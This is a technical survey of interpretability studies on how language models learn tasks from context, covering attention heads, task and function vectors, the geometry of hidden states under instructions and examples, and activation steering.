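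In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for two kinds of heads in Llama 3 8B. The outputs of *task-recognition heads* lie mostly in the space spanned by the label words' readout rows, while the outputs of *task-learning heads* favour the correct label over the others. Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were label words from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but lowered the share of label words by only about 10%.

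The first result partly follows from how the researchers chose the task-recognition heads, which they picked for pointing towards the label words. A more convincing test scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that the examples no longer showed which texts go with which label. Removing the task-learning heads then had little effect, while removing the task-recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

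Induction heads mostly resembled the task-recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for task recognition, but only in the top 50% for task learning. The very low accuracies in the table therefore mainly reflect failures to produce any label word. To measure directional alignment by itself, researchers would have to compare only the scores of the label words.

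### What zeroing a head can distort

Suppose a head's output is (5, 1) for one class and (5, −1) for the other. Setting the output to zero removes the class information, but also the constant 5, which later layers may use. Replacing the output with its average, (5, 0), removes only the class information. Zeroing a head can also disrupt heads in later layers, so some of the damage may come from those heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing one head made a later induction head much worse at attending to the right tokens.

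Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a different conclusion about induction heads. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* by replacing heads' outputs with their averages in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled labels and then inserted a head's average output from prompts with correct labels. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head was carrying information about the task.

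Induction heads and function-vector heads overlap a little. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced accuracy far more.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to different uses of the term "induction head". Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by how they behave on repeated sequences of random tokens. Yang and colleagues ranked heads by how much attention they paid from the final colon to the labels of the examples, and function-vector heads typically attend to those labels too. Many of the heads that Yang and colleagues call induction heads may therefore be function-vector heads. Their experiments support the claim that heads that attend to the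 example labels are important, but not necessarily that heads that copy repeated sequences are.

### Task vectors

If examples mainly show the model which task to do, we should be able to extract that information and use it without the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) did this in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, with prompts like "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →". They first ran the model on the examples with an unrelated dummy query in place of Peru, and stored the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer as the *task vector*. They then ran the model on only "Peru →" and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the task vector. The vector can't contain the answer for Peru because Peru wasn't in the prompt that produced it.

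Across 18 simple tasks, models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters that were given a task vector instead of examples kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they reached with real examples. With neither, accuracy was 10 to 20%. The task vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a task of writing letters in upper case, the model wrote the letter in upper case 77% of the time.

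Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They averaged the outputs of the most influential heads over many prompts for one task and summed the averages. In Llama 2 70B, they used 100 heads and added the sum at layer 26 of 80. On six tasks, such as finding antonyms and capitals, this raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only queries that the model got right with ten examples, so these accuracies are relative to its ten-example performance.

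Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect. Directly before the readout, adding the same vector to every query can only change each word's score by the same amount for every query. In a middle layer it can do more, because nonlinear steps follow. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones. It outputs 0 for both. If a task vector adds 1 to x, the output becomes 1 for favourable reviews and stays 0 for unfavourable ones. The neuron can then write this difference along u₊ − u₋, which aligns the classes with the readout.

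Yang and colleagues connected task vectors to their classification experiments by summing the average outputs of the induction heads. Adding this sum at layer 30 of Llama 2 70B substantially improved accuracy on prompts without examples. In the follow-up by Yang, Cho and Inoue, vectors from task-recognition heads worked best for classification, but vectors from task-learning heads worked better when the model had to write a positive or negative film review, a task with no short list of label words to recognise.

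The model may also copy task vectors between positions by itself. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) describes attention heads that copy from the earlier colons to the final one. The hidden state at each earlier colon contains the model's prediction for that example, based on all the examples before it, so it is already a task vector. It is less clear why training produces such vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that in simplified transformers they serve as a backup when training randomly drops tokens, but don't improve predictions from intact examples.

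*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed vectors fail on complex tasks in which the answer depends on details of the input. Xiong and colleagues start instead from the formula for a single head, in which a prompt multiplies the head's output by 1 − λ and adds λu. They average both the factor and the added vector over several inputs, then apply them in runs without examples, so the change depends on what the head computes from the current input. This worked better overall than the fixed vectors they compared it with, on eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning, and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

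### Unfamiliar labels

Replacing the label words with symbols changes the direction the readout needs, but not the texts or classes. Yang and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "@" and "#" in the examples and expected the model to answer with the symbols. Accuracy fell, and alignment rose much less in the later layers.

In an experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, three symbols replaced the labels "true", "maybe" and "false". The word "False" became prominent in layer 24 of Llama 2 70B, although the examples didn't contain it. The symbols appeared only in layer 45, and they competed with the original words up to the last layer, 80. The model seems to separate the classes by their usual names first, then translate those names into the new labels, but not completely. The evidence for this order is suggestive at best, because it is a list of the ten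 words that the main directions in each layer decode to.

Yang, Cho and Inoue also replaced the labels with tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the task-recognition heads they had found with the original labels then had little effect. Those heads seem to promote particular words, and other parts of the model must have promoted the new labels.

A copying mechanism should fail completely if the right label isn't in the examples. In a test by Yang and colleagues, models had to name the professions of famous people after four examples, none of which included the right profession. Llama 2 70B was still right 57.78% of the time, compared with 78.89% when at least one example included it. Removing its induction heads lowered accuracy to 37.78% when no example included the right profession, a much smaller drop than in the main experiment. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 68.89% to 6.67%. Induction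 heads therefore seem to do more than copy the right word, at least in some models. For example, they may make professions in general more likely as outputs.

### Separating tasks instead of classes

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, also found two stages, but they compared hidden states from different tasks. Their tasks included giving the next letter and writing a letter in upper case, usually with 15 examples in the prompt. For every pair of tasks s and t, they computed

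(variance within s + variance within t) / (2 × squared distance between their averages)

and added up the results. The sum is low if prompts for the same task have similar hidden states and different tasks are far apart.

In Llama 3, Pythia and several other models, the sum fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones, while in a model with random weights it stayed flat. Task vectors worked best when taken from the layer where the sum was lowest, and the logit lens began to produce the right answers from about the same layer. The models seem to identify the task first and then apply it to the query. Accuracy dropped little when up to 40% of the examples were wrong, and the tasks stayed distinguishable in the middle layers.

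The rise in the later layers can happen while the answers improve, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the classes have become less separable. In the example with classes A and B, the repair moves the classes apart along the readout's direction and raises the model's accuracy from 50% to 100%. It also raises the variance of the four states from 10 to 14 while their average stays at the origin, so the sum that Jiang and colleagues use would rise too.

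## Do instructions, examples and trained prompt vectors work in the same way?

An instruction, a set of labelled examples and a soft prompt can give a model similar accuracy on the same task, but they change different hidden states. Kirsanov and colleagues compared the three by measuring manifold capacity, which is high when a hyperplane can easily separate the classes. They used the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the experiments with Gemma 2 2B.

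### Where each kind of prompt acts

The researchers needed sentences with several independent labels, so they had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write them. Each of the 1,000 sentences has one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. For example, a sentence about an old printer that suddenly starts printing binary code is labeled surprise, technology and humorous.

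The instruction listed the five categories. The example prompts contained 1 to 40 labelled sentences, and the soft prompts consisted of 1 to 20 vectors trained on 500 of the sentences. A control prompt contained only the sentence to be classified, between the words "Text:" and "Category:". At every layer, the researchers computed capacity both from the average hidden state of that sentence's tokens and from the hidden state of the last token, where the model gives its answer. The table shows the changes relative to the control prompt.

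| Prompt | Capacity at the sentence's tokens | Capacity at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | little change | higher from about layer 8 of 32 to the end |
| Examples | higher in early and middle layers | higher than with an instruction |
| Soft prompt | no early rise, changes in later layers | higher in later layers, ending between the other two |

The effect of examples on the sentence's tokens came mostly from the example texts, since it was about the same when letters replaced the category names or when the names were consistently swapped. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from seeing the kind of sentence it will have to classify. They didn't test unrelated text of the same length, so part of the effect could come from having more text before the sentence.

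The instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer examples, even though the examples produced higher capacity at the last token. One likely reason is that the instruction names all five categories, while a prompt with fewer than five examples leaves out at least one.

Soft prompts were more accurate than examples, and a single trained vector did about as well as twenty. The comparison favours soft prompts, because they learned from 500 labelled sentences, while the longest example prompt had 40. It makes sense that they take effect late, since training directly rewards only a higher score for the right label at the readout, not a better encoding of the sentence.

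Training the model's weights also seems to take effect in the later layers. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared examples with fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They clustered the last token's hidden states and checked what each cluster's members had in common. With five examples, the clusters in the early layers closely matched the subjects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement in Llama 3 8B rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82. Fine-tuning instead sharpened clusters for the answer letters in the second half of the model. However, the examples were relevant to the question, so prompts on the same subject probably shared much of the text before the question, which could produce some of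 the early clustering.

### Examples of a different task

Because every sentence had three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model to classify topics and measure how separable the sentiments were. Examples of topic classification also raised the capacity for sentiment at the sentence's tokens in the middle layers, though less than examples of sentiment classification did.

At the last token, examples of another task raised capacity in the earlier layers but lowered it in the later ones, and adding more examples strengthened both effects. Soft prompts for another task lowered capacity in the later layers even more, including at the sentence's own tokens.

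This fits the earlier evidence that the last layers mainly keep information that helps predict the next token, since a sentence's sentiment does not affect whether the answer is "Politics" or "Sports".

The sentiment information may remain even though capacity drops, and a separately trained classifier might still identify the sentiment well. Each class's cloud of points occupied fewer dimensions with more examples, whether or not the examples matched the task. The drop in capacity came from how the clouds lay relative to one another and to the origin.

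### When accuracy changes but capacity doesn't

With five examples, the model's accuracy on sentiment ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which examples the researchers drew, but capacity at the last token hardly varied. Even in the worst runs, capacity in the final layer was clearly higher than with an instruction, and its profile across the layers was nearly the same as in the best runs. The choice of examples therefore seems to mainly affect alignment with the readout.

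Kirsanov and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, counted any word outside the categories as an error, which could explain why accuracy fell below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Swapped labels also left capacity high while accuracy fell. In these prompts, the examples might consistently label joyful sentences "Anger", with similar swaps for the other sentiments. The model's accuracy was poor under both the new labels and the original ones. Capacity doesn't depend on what the classes are called, so the high value means the model still grouped the sentences by sentiment but didn't reliably connect the groups to either set of labels. When single letters replaced the sentiment names, capacity at the last token was much lower, so the readout was probably not the only problem there.

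Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation for the failure with swapped labels. They gave three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters the same examples twice, once with natural labels such as "animal" and "food" and once with the two labels exchanged. For each prompt they computed a margin, the logarithm of the probability of the label that the examples call for, minus the same logarithm for the other label. They then split the two margins into a part R that follows the examples and a part P that follows the meaning of the words:

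margin with natural labels = R + P

margin with exchanged labels = R − P

In Qwen3-4B, R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. With natural labels, they add up to a margin of 5.4, so the right label is about 220 times as probable as the other. With exchanged labels, they nearly cancel, and the label that fits the examples is about 1.4 times as probable as the other.

Any two margins can be split like this, so the equations alone don't show that there are two mechanisms. Removing parts of the models gives better evidence. Removing the feed-forward layers, except for certain late ones, lowered the margin by 3.8 with natural labels but only by 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the influence of word meaning lies largely outside the attention heads that retrieve labels from the examples.

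### Order and format in newer models

The order of the examples matters too. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and tried each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets.

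If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.0 points means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, far less than the 50 points in the five-example experiment. This may be because Li and colleagues included two examples of every category in their classification prompts, so all the label words appeared. In GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points versus 2.0).

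Testing up to 128 orders of the examples on separate labelled data could identify a good one. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

Gao and Gao found a mechanism that may contribute to these effects. In Qwen3-4B, about two dozen attention heads lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. Disabling these heads nearly tripled the margin but biased the model towards the most recent label. If the heads correct this bias too weakly or too strongly for a particular prompt, moving the last example could change the answer.

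Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always make their order less important. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) compared five orders of the same examples. On tasks without written reasoning, the order made little difference to Qwen2.5 14B when there were many examples. On reasoning tasks with worked solutions, Qwen3 14B's accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew.

Changes of format can have much larger effects. In earlier work described by *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), changing only details such as spacing, separators and capital letters shifted the accuracy of some models by up to 76 points. More capable models were less sensitive, but still affected. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested models on calculating how electricity flows through a network. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 3.1 times as large with the worst of four formats as with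 the best, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar results with all four.

Some of this sensitivity concerns the form of the answer. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 outputs from four instruction-tuned models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the output. A model can lose points for an answer in an unexpected form, as the model in the five-example experiment could for a word outside the five categories.

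In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models in use in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was 90% accurate on 68 cases governed by rules with nested exceptions. When the prompt told it to check each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 cases, and accuracy fell to 65%. The new prompt changed what the model was told to do as well as the wording. On a set of legal tasks, Simpson and colleagues attribute much of GPT-5.4's shortfall to the prompt format. They also found that some results changed within a month under the same model name. They work for a company that sells a competing rule engine.

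Models were therefore still sensitive to prompts in 2026, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models and tasks. The evidence about format and wording covers large commercial models, while the evidence about order comes almost entirely from small ones. These tests also don't show whether poor alignment with the readout is the cause, because checking that requires access to the hidden states.

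### When a relevant prompt doesn't help

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, found no consistent sign that a question about sentiment makes sentiment easier to read from a model's representations than a question about topics does. Such a difference would be expected if prompts improved representations by specifying the task. They tested BERT, RoBERTa (similar to BERT but trained on more text) and GPT-2 with 26 templates: five for each of four tasks, five made of random words, and the text alone. The table shows some of their probe scores, computed from the average of all token vectors in the last layer. The scores for toxic comments are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, and the others are accuracies.

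| Test | Text alone | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts | Topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 | 61.09 |
| Toxic comments, GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 | 86.95 |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 | 90.53 |
| News topics, BERT | 90.37 | 90.36 | 90.46 | 90.43 | 90.38 |

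Relevant prompts did best only for film reviews in BERT, where they beat random words by 0.21 points. In two of the other tests, the text alone did best. In the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the probes were close to chance with every prompt, so those results provide little evidence about relevance.

These findings conflict less with those of Kirsanov and colleagues than they seem to. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested only instructions and mostly measured averages over all tokens. Kirsanov and colleagues also found that instructions hardly changed the average over the sentence's tokens. They found a large effect at the last token, which Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy didn't examine separately in GPT-2. In BERT, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy did examine the special marker token at the start. In the last layer, all the prompts made news topics easier to read from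 it, but topic prompts helped slightly less than toxicity prompts. The marker is only a rough counterpart to a decoder's last token, because BERT doesn't produce its answer there.

The studies also measure separability differently. In one experiment, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy averaged each text's vector with a fixed vector for the instruction. This shifted and rescaled all the text vectors in the same way, and the probe scores barely changed, staying between 60.47 and 60.49 in BERT's last layer. The same operation can change capacity, which is calculated using only hyperplanes through the origin. Some of the increases in capacity that Kirsanov and colleagues found could therefore come from a common shift, which wouldn't help a newly trained probe. The shift could still help the model, because its readout also has no offset.

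Probes may also miss improvements that capacity detects. A probe trained on 25,000 labelled film reviews can find a good boundary even if the classes are widely scattered, and a more compact arrangement then adds little to its accuracy.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy suggest that their models may have had too little training, or that models may need instruction tuning before prompts improve their representations. Their models were much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B and learned from far less text. But a lack of instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Kirsanov and colleagues also used base models. The choice of token position and measure could account for most of the conflict. Neither study varied model size enough to show how much it contributes.

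### Do instructions and examples produce the same task vector?

Instructions and examples must both specify the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do this through the same attention heads. It extends the function vectors of Todd and colleagues from examples to instructions.

The search for function-vector heads normally starts from examples with shuffled labels. Davidson and colleagues instead replaced an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" with random tokens, a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task. They then looked for heads whose average output under the real instruction made the right answer more likely.

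They built a vector from the top 20 attention heads and added it about a third of the way through the model when the prompt had no instruction. In the best models, this raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. With written instructions, the instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters reached 83 to 85% accuracy.

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The larger models have 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4, on average. Four is about ten times that, but most of the heads in the two sets are still different at both model sizes.

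Different heads can write the same vector to the residual stream, so a difference in heads doesn't prove that the two signals differ. Adding both vectors worked better than adding either one in three of the four main models, which suggests that they contain different information. But in some cases, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come from adding a larger vector.

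Davidson and colleagues also chose heads using one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs using the other. Accuracy usually fell less when they used instructions to choose the heads and examples to record the outputs than when they did the reverse. They take this to mean that instructions rely on heads that also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples contribute less to following instructions.

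Instruction tuning seems to improve a model's ability to produce the signal more than its ability to use it. In three base models, instruction vectors taken from each model's tuned version worked almost as well as they did in that version. But they helped little or not at all in the base versions of Llama 3.2.

These results cover about 50 simple tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating words. Davidson and colleagues left out sentiment and news classification because the instructions for those tasks often didn't specify the form of the answer. The study therefore doesn't directly test the kind of task that Kirsanov and colleagues used.

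### How the structure of a context changes its geometry

The effect of a context also depends on whether it is one continuous sequence or a series of separate examples. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, studied this in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends. If h_k is the hidden state of token k, the step to the next token is v_k = h_(k+1) − h_k, and the angle between two steps satisfies

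cos(angle) = v_k · v_(k+1) / (|v_k| |v_(k+1)|)

A path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) turns by 0 degrees, while a path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees. The straighter the path, the better linear extrapolation predicts the next hidden state.

In one experiment, the researchers placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model long random walks between neighbouring words, but not the grid itself. As the walk got longer, the model gave higher scores to neighbours on the grid, and the path through the middle layers became straighter. The average straightness and the neighbours' scores had a correlation of 0.99. But this correlation is based on only five context lengths, and two quantities that both grow with context will correlate even if neither affects the other.

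Separate examples had a different effect. Adding examples to prompts such as "Q: Latvia A: Riga" steadily straightened only the path through the fixed text between question and answer. The path through the question became less straight after the first example, and the path through the answer didn't change significantly. On riddles, the answer's path was less straight with eight examples than with none.

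This is consistent with the finding that examples increase capacity, because straightness compares successive tokens within one text, while capacity compares classes across many texts. The hidden states for two answers can lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane whether or not the paths leading to them bend. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models handle continuous sequences differently from separate examples. They didn't test whether changing the straightness directly affects predictions, so straightness may be only a by-product of better prediction.

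## How simple is the change that an instruction makes?

An instruction has its clearest effect on the last token, where the model gives its answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) tested how complicated that effect is in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*. They ran the same texts and images under two different instructions and looked for a single rule that converts every hidden state from one run into its counterpart from the other. Adding a fixed vector accounted for the largest share of the change, but reproducing how the new instruction groups the inputs required a more general linear map.

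### Five kinds of map

Suppose someone in a short story gets good news at a performance review. Instruction A asks for the story's topic, "career", and instruction B asks for its emotion, "joy". Let x and y be the last token's hidden states at a given layer under A and B. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map f to all stories at once, bringing f(x) as close as possible to y.

| Map | Formula | What it adds |
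|---|---|---|
| Shift | x + b | moves all states by the same vector |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | turns or mirrors the whole cloud and changes its size |
| Rotation with per-axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | stretches each coordinate by its own factor |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | stretches and shears in any direction |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | bends the cloud |

Here x is a row vector, a and b are fixed vectors, c is a positive number, Q is a rotation or reflection, D is a diagonal matrix and M is any matrix. The function g is a feed-forward network with 512 neurons.

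The three language models, OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, received 1,920 stories combining eight emotions with eight topics, 1,440 passages in six writing styles, and 1,247 texts containing numbers. Three vision-language models, BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, received 1,600 images that evoke emotions, 1,920 images in seven visual styles, and 1,000 photographs for questions about people. The pairs of instructions came in six groups, shown here with examples for the stories.

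| Group | Instruction A | Instruction B |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes, open questions | What topic is this text about? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Two attributes, yes-or-no questions | Is this about a career? | Does this text express joy? |
| One attribute, open to yes-or-no | What emotion does this text express? | Does this text express joy? |
| One attribute, yes-or-no questions | Does this text express joy? | Does this text express sadness? |
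| Irrelevant to open | What is the capital of France? | What emotion does this text express? |
| Irrelevant to yes-or-no | What is the capital of France? | Does this text express joy? |

The researchers split each dataset into five parts, fitted the maps on four and tested them on the fifth, until each part had served as the test set. The score is the share of the change that a map explains on the test inputs:

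R² = 1 − Σ |y − f(x)|² / Σ |y − x|²

### How much each map explains

The change in the hidden states from one open question to another grew with depth. Its squared size was 0.01% to 1% of the hidden states' squared size in the early layers and 10% to 100% at the top.

The shift explained the largest share of the change in all six groups. The step to an affine map added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Per-axis scaling and the nonlinear map each added less. The shift dominated in early layers, while the other maps contributed mainly in middle and late ones. In early layers, the shift explained less of the change in OPT-2.7B, the oldest and smallest of the language models, than in Llama and Qwen.

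In Llama, maps fitted with a reworded emotion question predicted the effect of the original question almost as well as maps fitted with the original, except in the earliest layers. The maps depended more on the inputs than on the question's wording. When the researchers fitted them on the stories and tested them on the writing-style passages, the shift explained much less in the deeper layers.

A map can explain most of the change but leave out the part that matters for the task. Suppose topic and emotion each have two values, t = ±1 and e = ±1. The hidden state is (t, 0.2e, 0) under the topic question and (0.2t, e, 5) under the emotion question.

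| Map | Share of the change explained | Silhouette score of the emotions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | −0.39 |
| Shift | 95.1% | −0.39 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 96.6% | −0.39 |
| Rotation with per-axis scaling | 100% | 0.80 |

Moving, rotating or uniformly scaling a cloud of points doesn't change the relative distances between them, so the remaining 3.4% of the change produces all of the improvement in the silhouette score.

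In the experiments, too, per-axis scaling brought the distances between hidden states somewhat closer to the grouping that instruction B calls for. The affine map helped much more and was the first to come close to the geometry under B. One likely reason is that per-axis scaling works only along the coordinate axes, and the directions for topic and emotion needn't line up with them.

The nonlinear map did best, but it beat the affine map by less than the affine map beat per-axis scaling. This comparison may underrate nonlinear maps, because the output of a network with 512 neurons can vary in at most 512 dimensions, while the affine map fitted on the stories can use up to 1,535.

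### Inserting the mapped state

To test whether the maps affect behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the models on new inputs under instruction A, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with f(x), and let the run continue. For comparison, they also inserted the true hidden state y from the run under B. This is the best result a single replacement can give, because the rest of the run still comes from A.

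A keyword check measured whether the output addressed B's question and whether the answer was right. The shift alone changed the answers substantially, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the reference. In the paper's sample outputs, A asked whether there were people in an image and B asked how many. The table counts how often the mapped state led to the same number as y did.

| Inserted state | LLaVA-OneVision, layer 22 of 28 | Qwen3-VL, layer 27 of 36 |
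|---|---|---|
| Shift | 4 of 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | 6 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Rotation with per-axis scaling | 6 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Affine | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |
| Nonlinear | 7 of 7 | 5 of 5 |

These examples are hand-picked, so the counts aren't estimates of accuracy. After a shift, Qwen3-VL still answered that there were people in the image.

In another example, A asked LLaVA-OneVision for the capital of France. Without an intervention, the model answered "Paris". With the shift, it answered "two" almost regardless of the image. With rotation and uniform scaling, it answered "five" and "four" for images where the reference gave the same numbers. The shift seems to make later layers produce a number, while the rotation seems to move information about the particular image to where those layers can use it. If so, that information was already in the last token's hidden state,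 even though the question was about France. But the remaining layers can still attend to the image, so they may have supplied some of it.

### What an affine map can't do

No affine map can make linearly inseparable classes separable, as the earlier derivation showed. So if an affine map fully described an instruction's effect on the last token, any emotions that are linearly separable under the emotion question would already be separable under the topic question. This is a mathematical inference that Cheng and Kriegeskorte's measurements of distances and behaviour can't confirm.

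Such a map can still improve the answers in three ways. It can align the classes with the fixed readout. It can move hidden states across the thresholds of later nonlinear layers, so that those layers process the classes differently. It can also widen the margin. In the example with t and e, a flat boundary separates the emotions under both questions, but the margin grows from 0.2 to 1.

An instruction to lie requires reversing the order of the inputs between two labels. Ignoring normalisation, a shift directly before the readout can't do this, but a rotation can, by turning the direction that separates true from false. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes such a rotation in models instructed to lie about factual statements. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found that the angles between hidden states reflect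 how similar the predictions are, while the lengths carry information about the context that doesn't determine the prediction.

The fitted maps only approximate what the model does. For the stories, each affine map was fitted to 1,536 training inputs, while Llama's hidden states have 4,096 entries. The matrix M therefore sends most directions to zero, so it isn't invertible and could destroy separability.

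A bigger problem for the inference is that an instruction can make some classes linearly separable even when an affine map fits the change well. Let p and n again stand for the polarity of an adjective and the presence of a negation. Suppose the hidden state is (p, n, 0, 0) under one instruction and (p, n, 0.1pn, 1) under another. A shift explains 99% of this change, and no affine map explains more. But the remaining 1% comes from the product pn, which makes sentiment linearly separable where it wasn't before. Comparing linear probes on new inputs under both instructions would directly test whether an instruction makes classes separable.

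Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied only instructions without examples, in models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Their intervention changed one token at one layer, whereas a real instruction can affect every later token at every layer.

### Why a fixed vector can imitate an instruction

*Activation steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its hidden states during a run, most simply by adding a fixed vector. The usual choice of vector is

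s = average hidden state with the behaviour − average hidden state without it

If the two averages come from runs under B and A, s is the shift that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted. Adding s reproduces the largest part of the instruction's effect. Later nonlinear layers can turn the same shift into different answers for different inputs, as they do with task vectors.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers an explanation in terms of probability. Suppose the model weighs two hypotheses about how it should behave. By Bayes' rule,

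log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + log likelihood ratio of the prompt

In this account, examples in the prompt change the last term and a steering vector changes the term before it. Either change can raise the total enough for the model to switch to the new behaviour, so adding a vector should reduce the number of examples needed.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) show in *Steer Like the LLM* that an instruction's accumulated effect at a layer amounts to adding a fixed vector only if the effect has the same direction and strength at every token. In practice, its strength varies. When they prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly changed the hidden states of some response tokens and barely affected others.

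They therefore trained a steering method with variable strength. It adds

α · ReLU(w · h + b) · z

to each hidden state h, where z is the steering vector, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are trained. A token whose hidden state gives a negative w · h + b receives no push at all.

### Where a fixed vector fails

A fixed vector can work on average and still push many individual answers the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. For about a third of the questions, the vector lowered the score of the intended answer relative to the other one, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The same vector can help on some questions and hurt on others only because the model applies nonlinear steps after the vector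 is added.

Steering worked best when the hidden states for the two answers differed in similar directions across questions. It also worked better when the two groups of hidden states were well separated along the steering vector. Linear separability along one consistent direction therefore helps predict whether a fixed vector will work.

Even a steering vector that works may not be the direction in which the model represents the behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a vector s to the hidden state with a small strength α changes the output scores by about α J s, where J is the matrix of the scores' derivatives with respect to the hidden state. If J s₀ = 0, then s and s + s₀ have about the same effect. For example, if only the first coordinate affects the output, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2)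 have the same effect, although they point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.6.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two standard methods produced sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54, yet their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is weak evidence by itself, because two vectors that hardly affect sentiment would also produce similar outputs. The derivatives in J also change from prompt to prompt, so a vector s₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have some on another. But Braun and colleagues similarly found that vectors trained with different kinds of prompts performed about equally well, even though their cosines were as low as 0.07.

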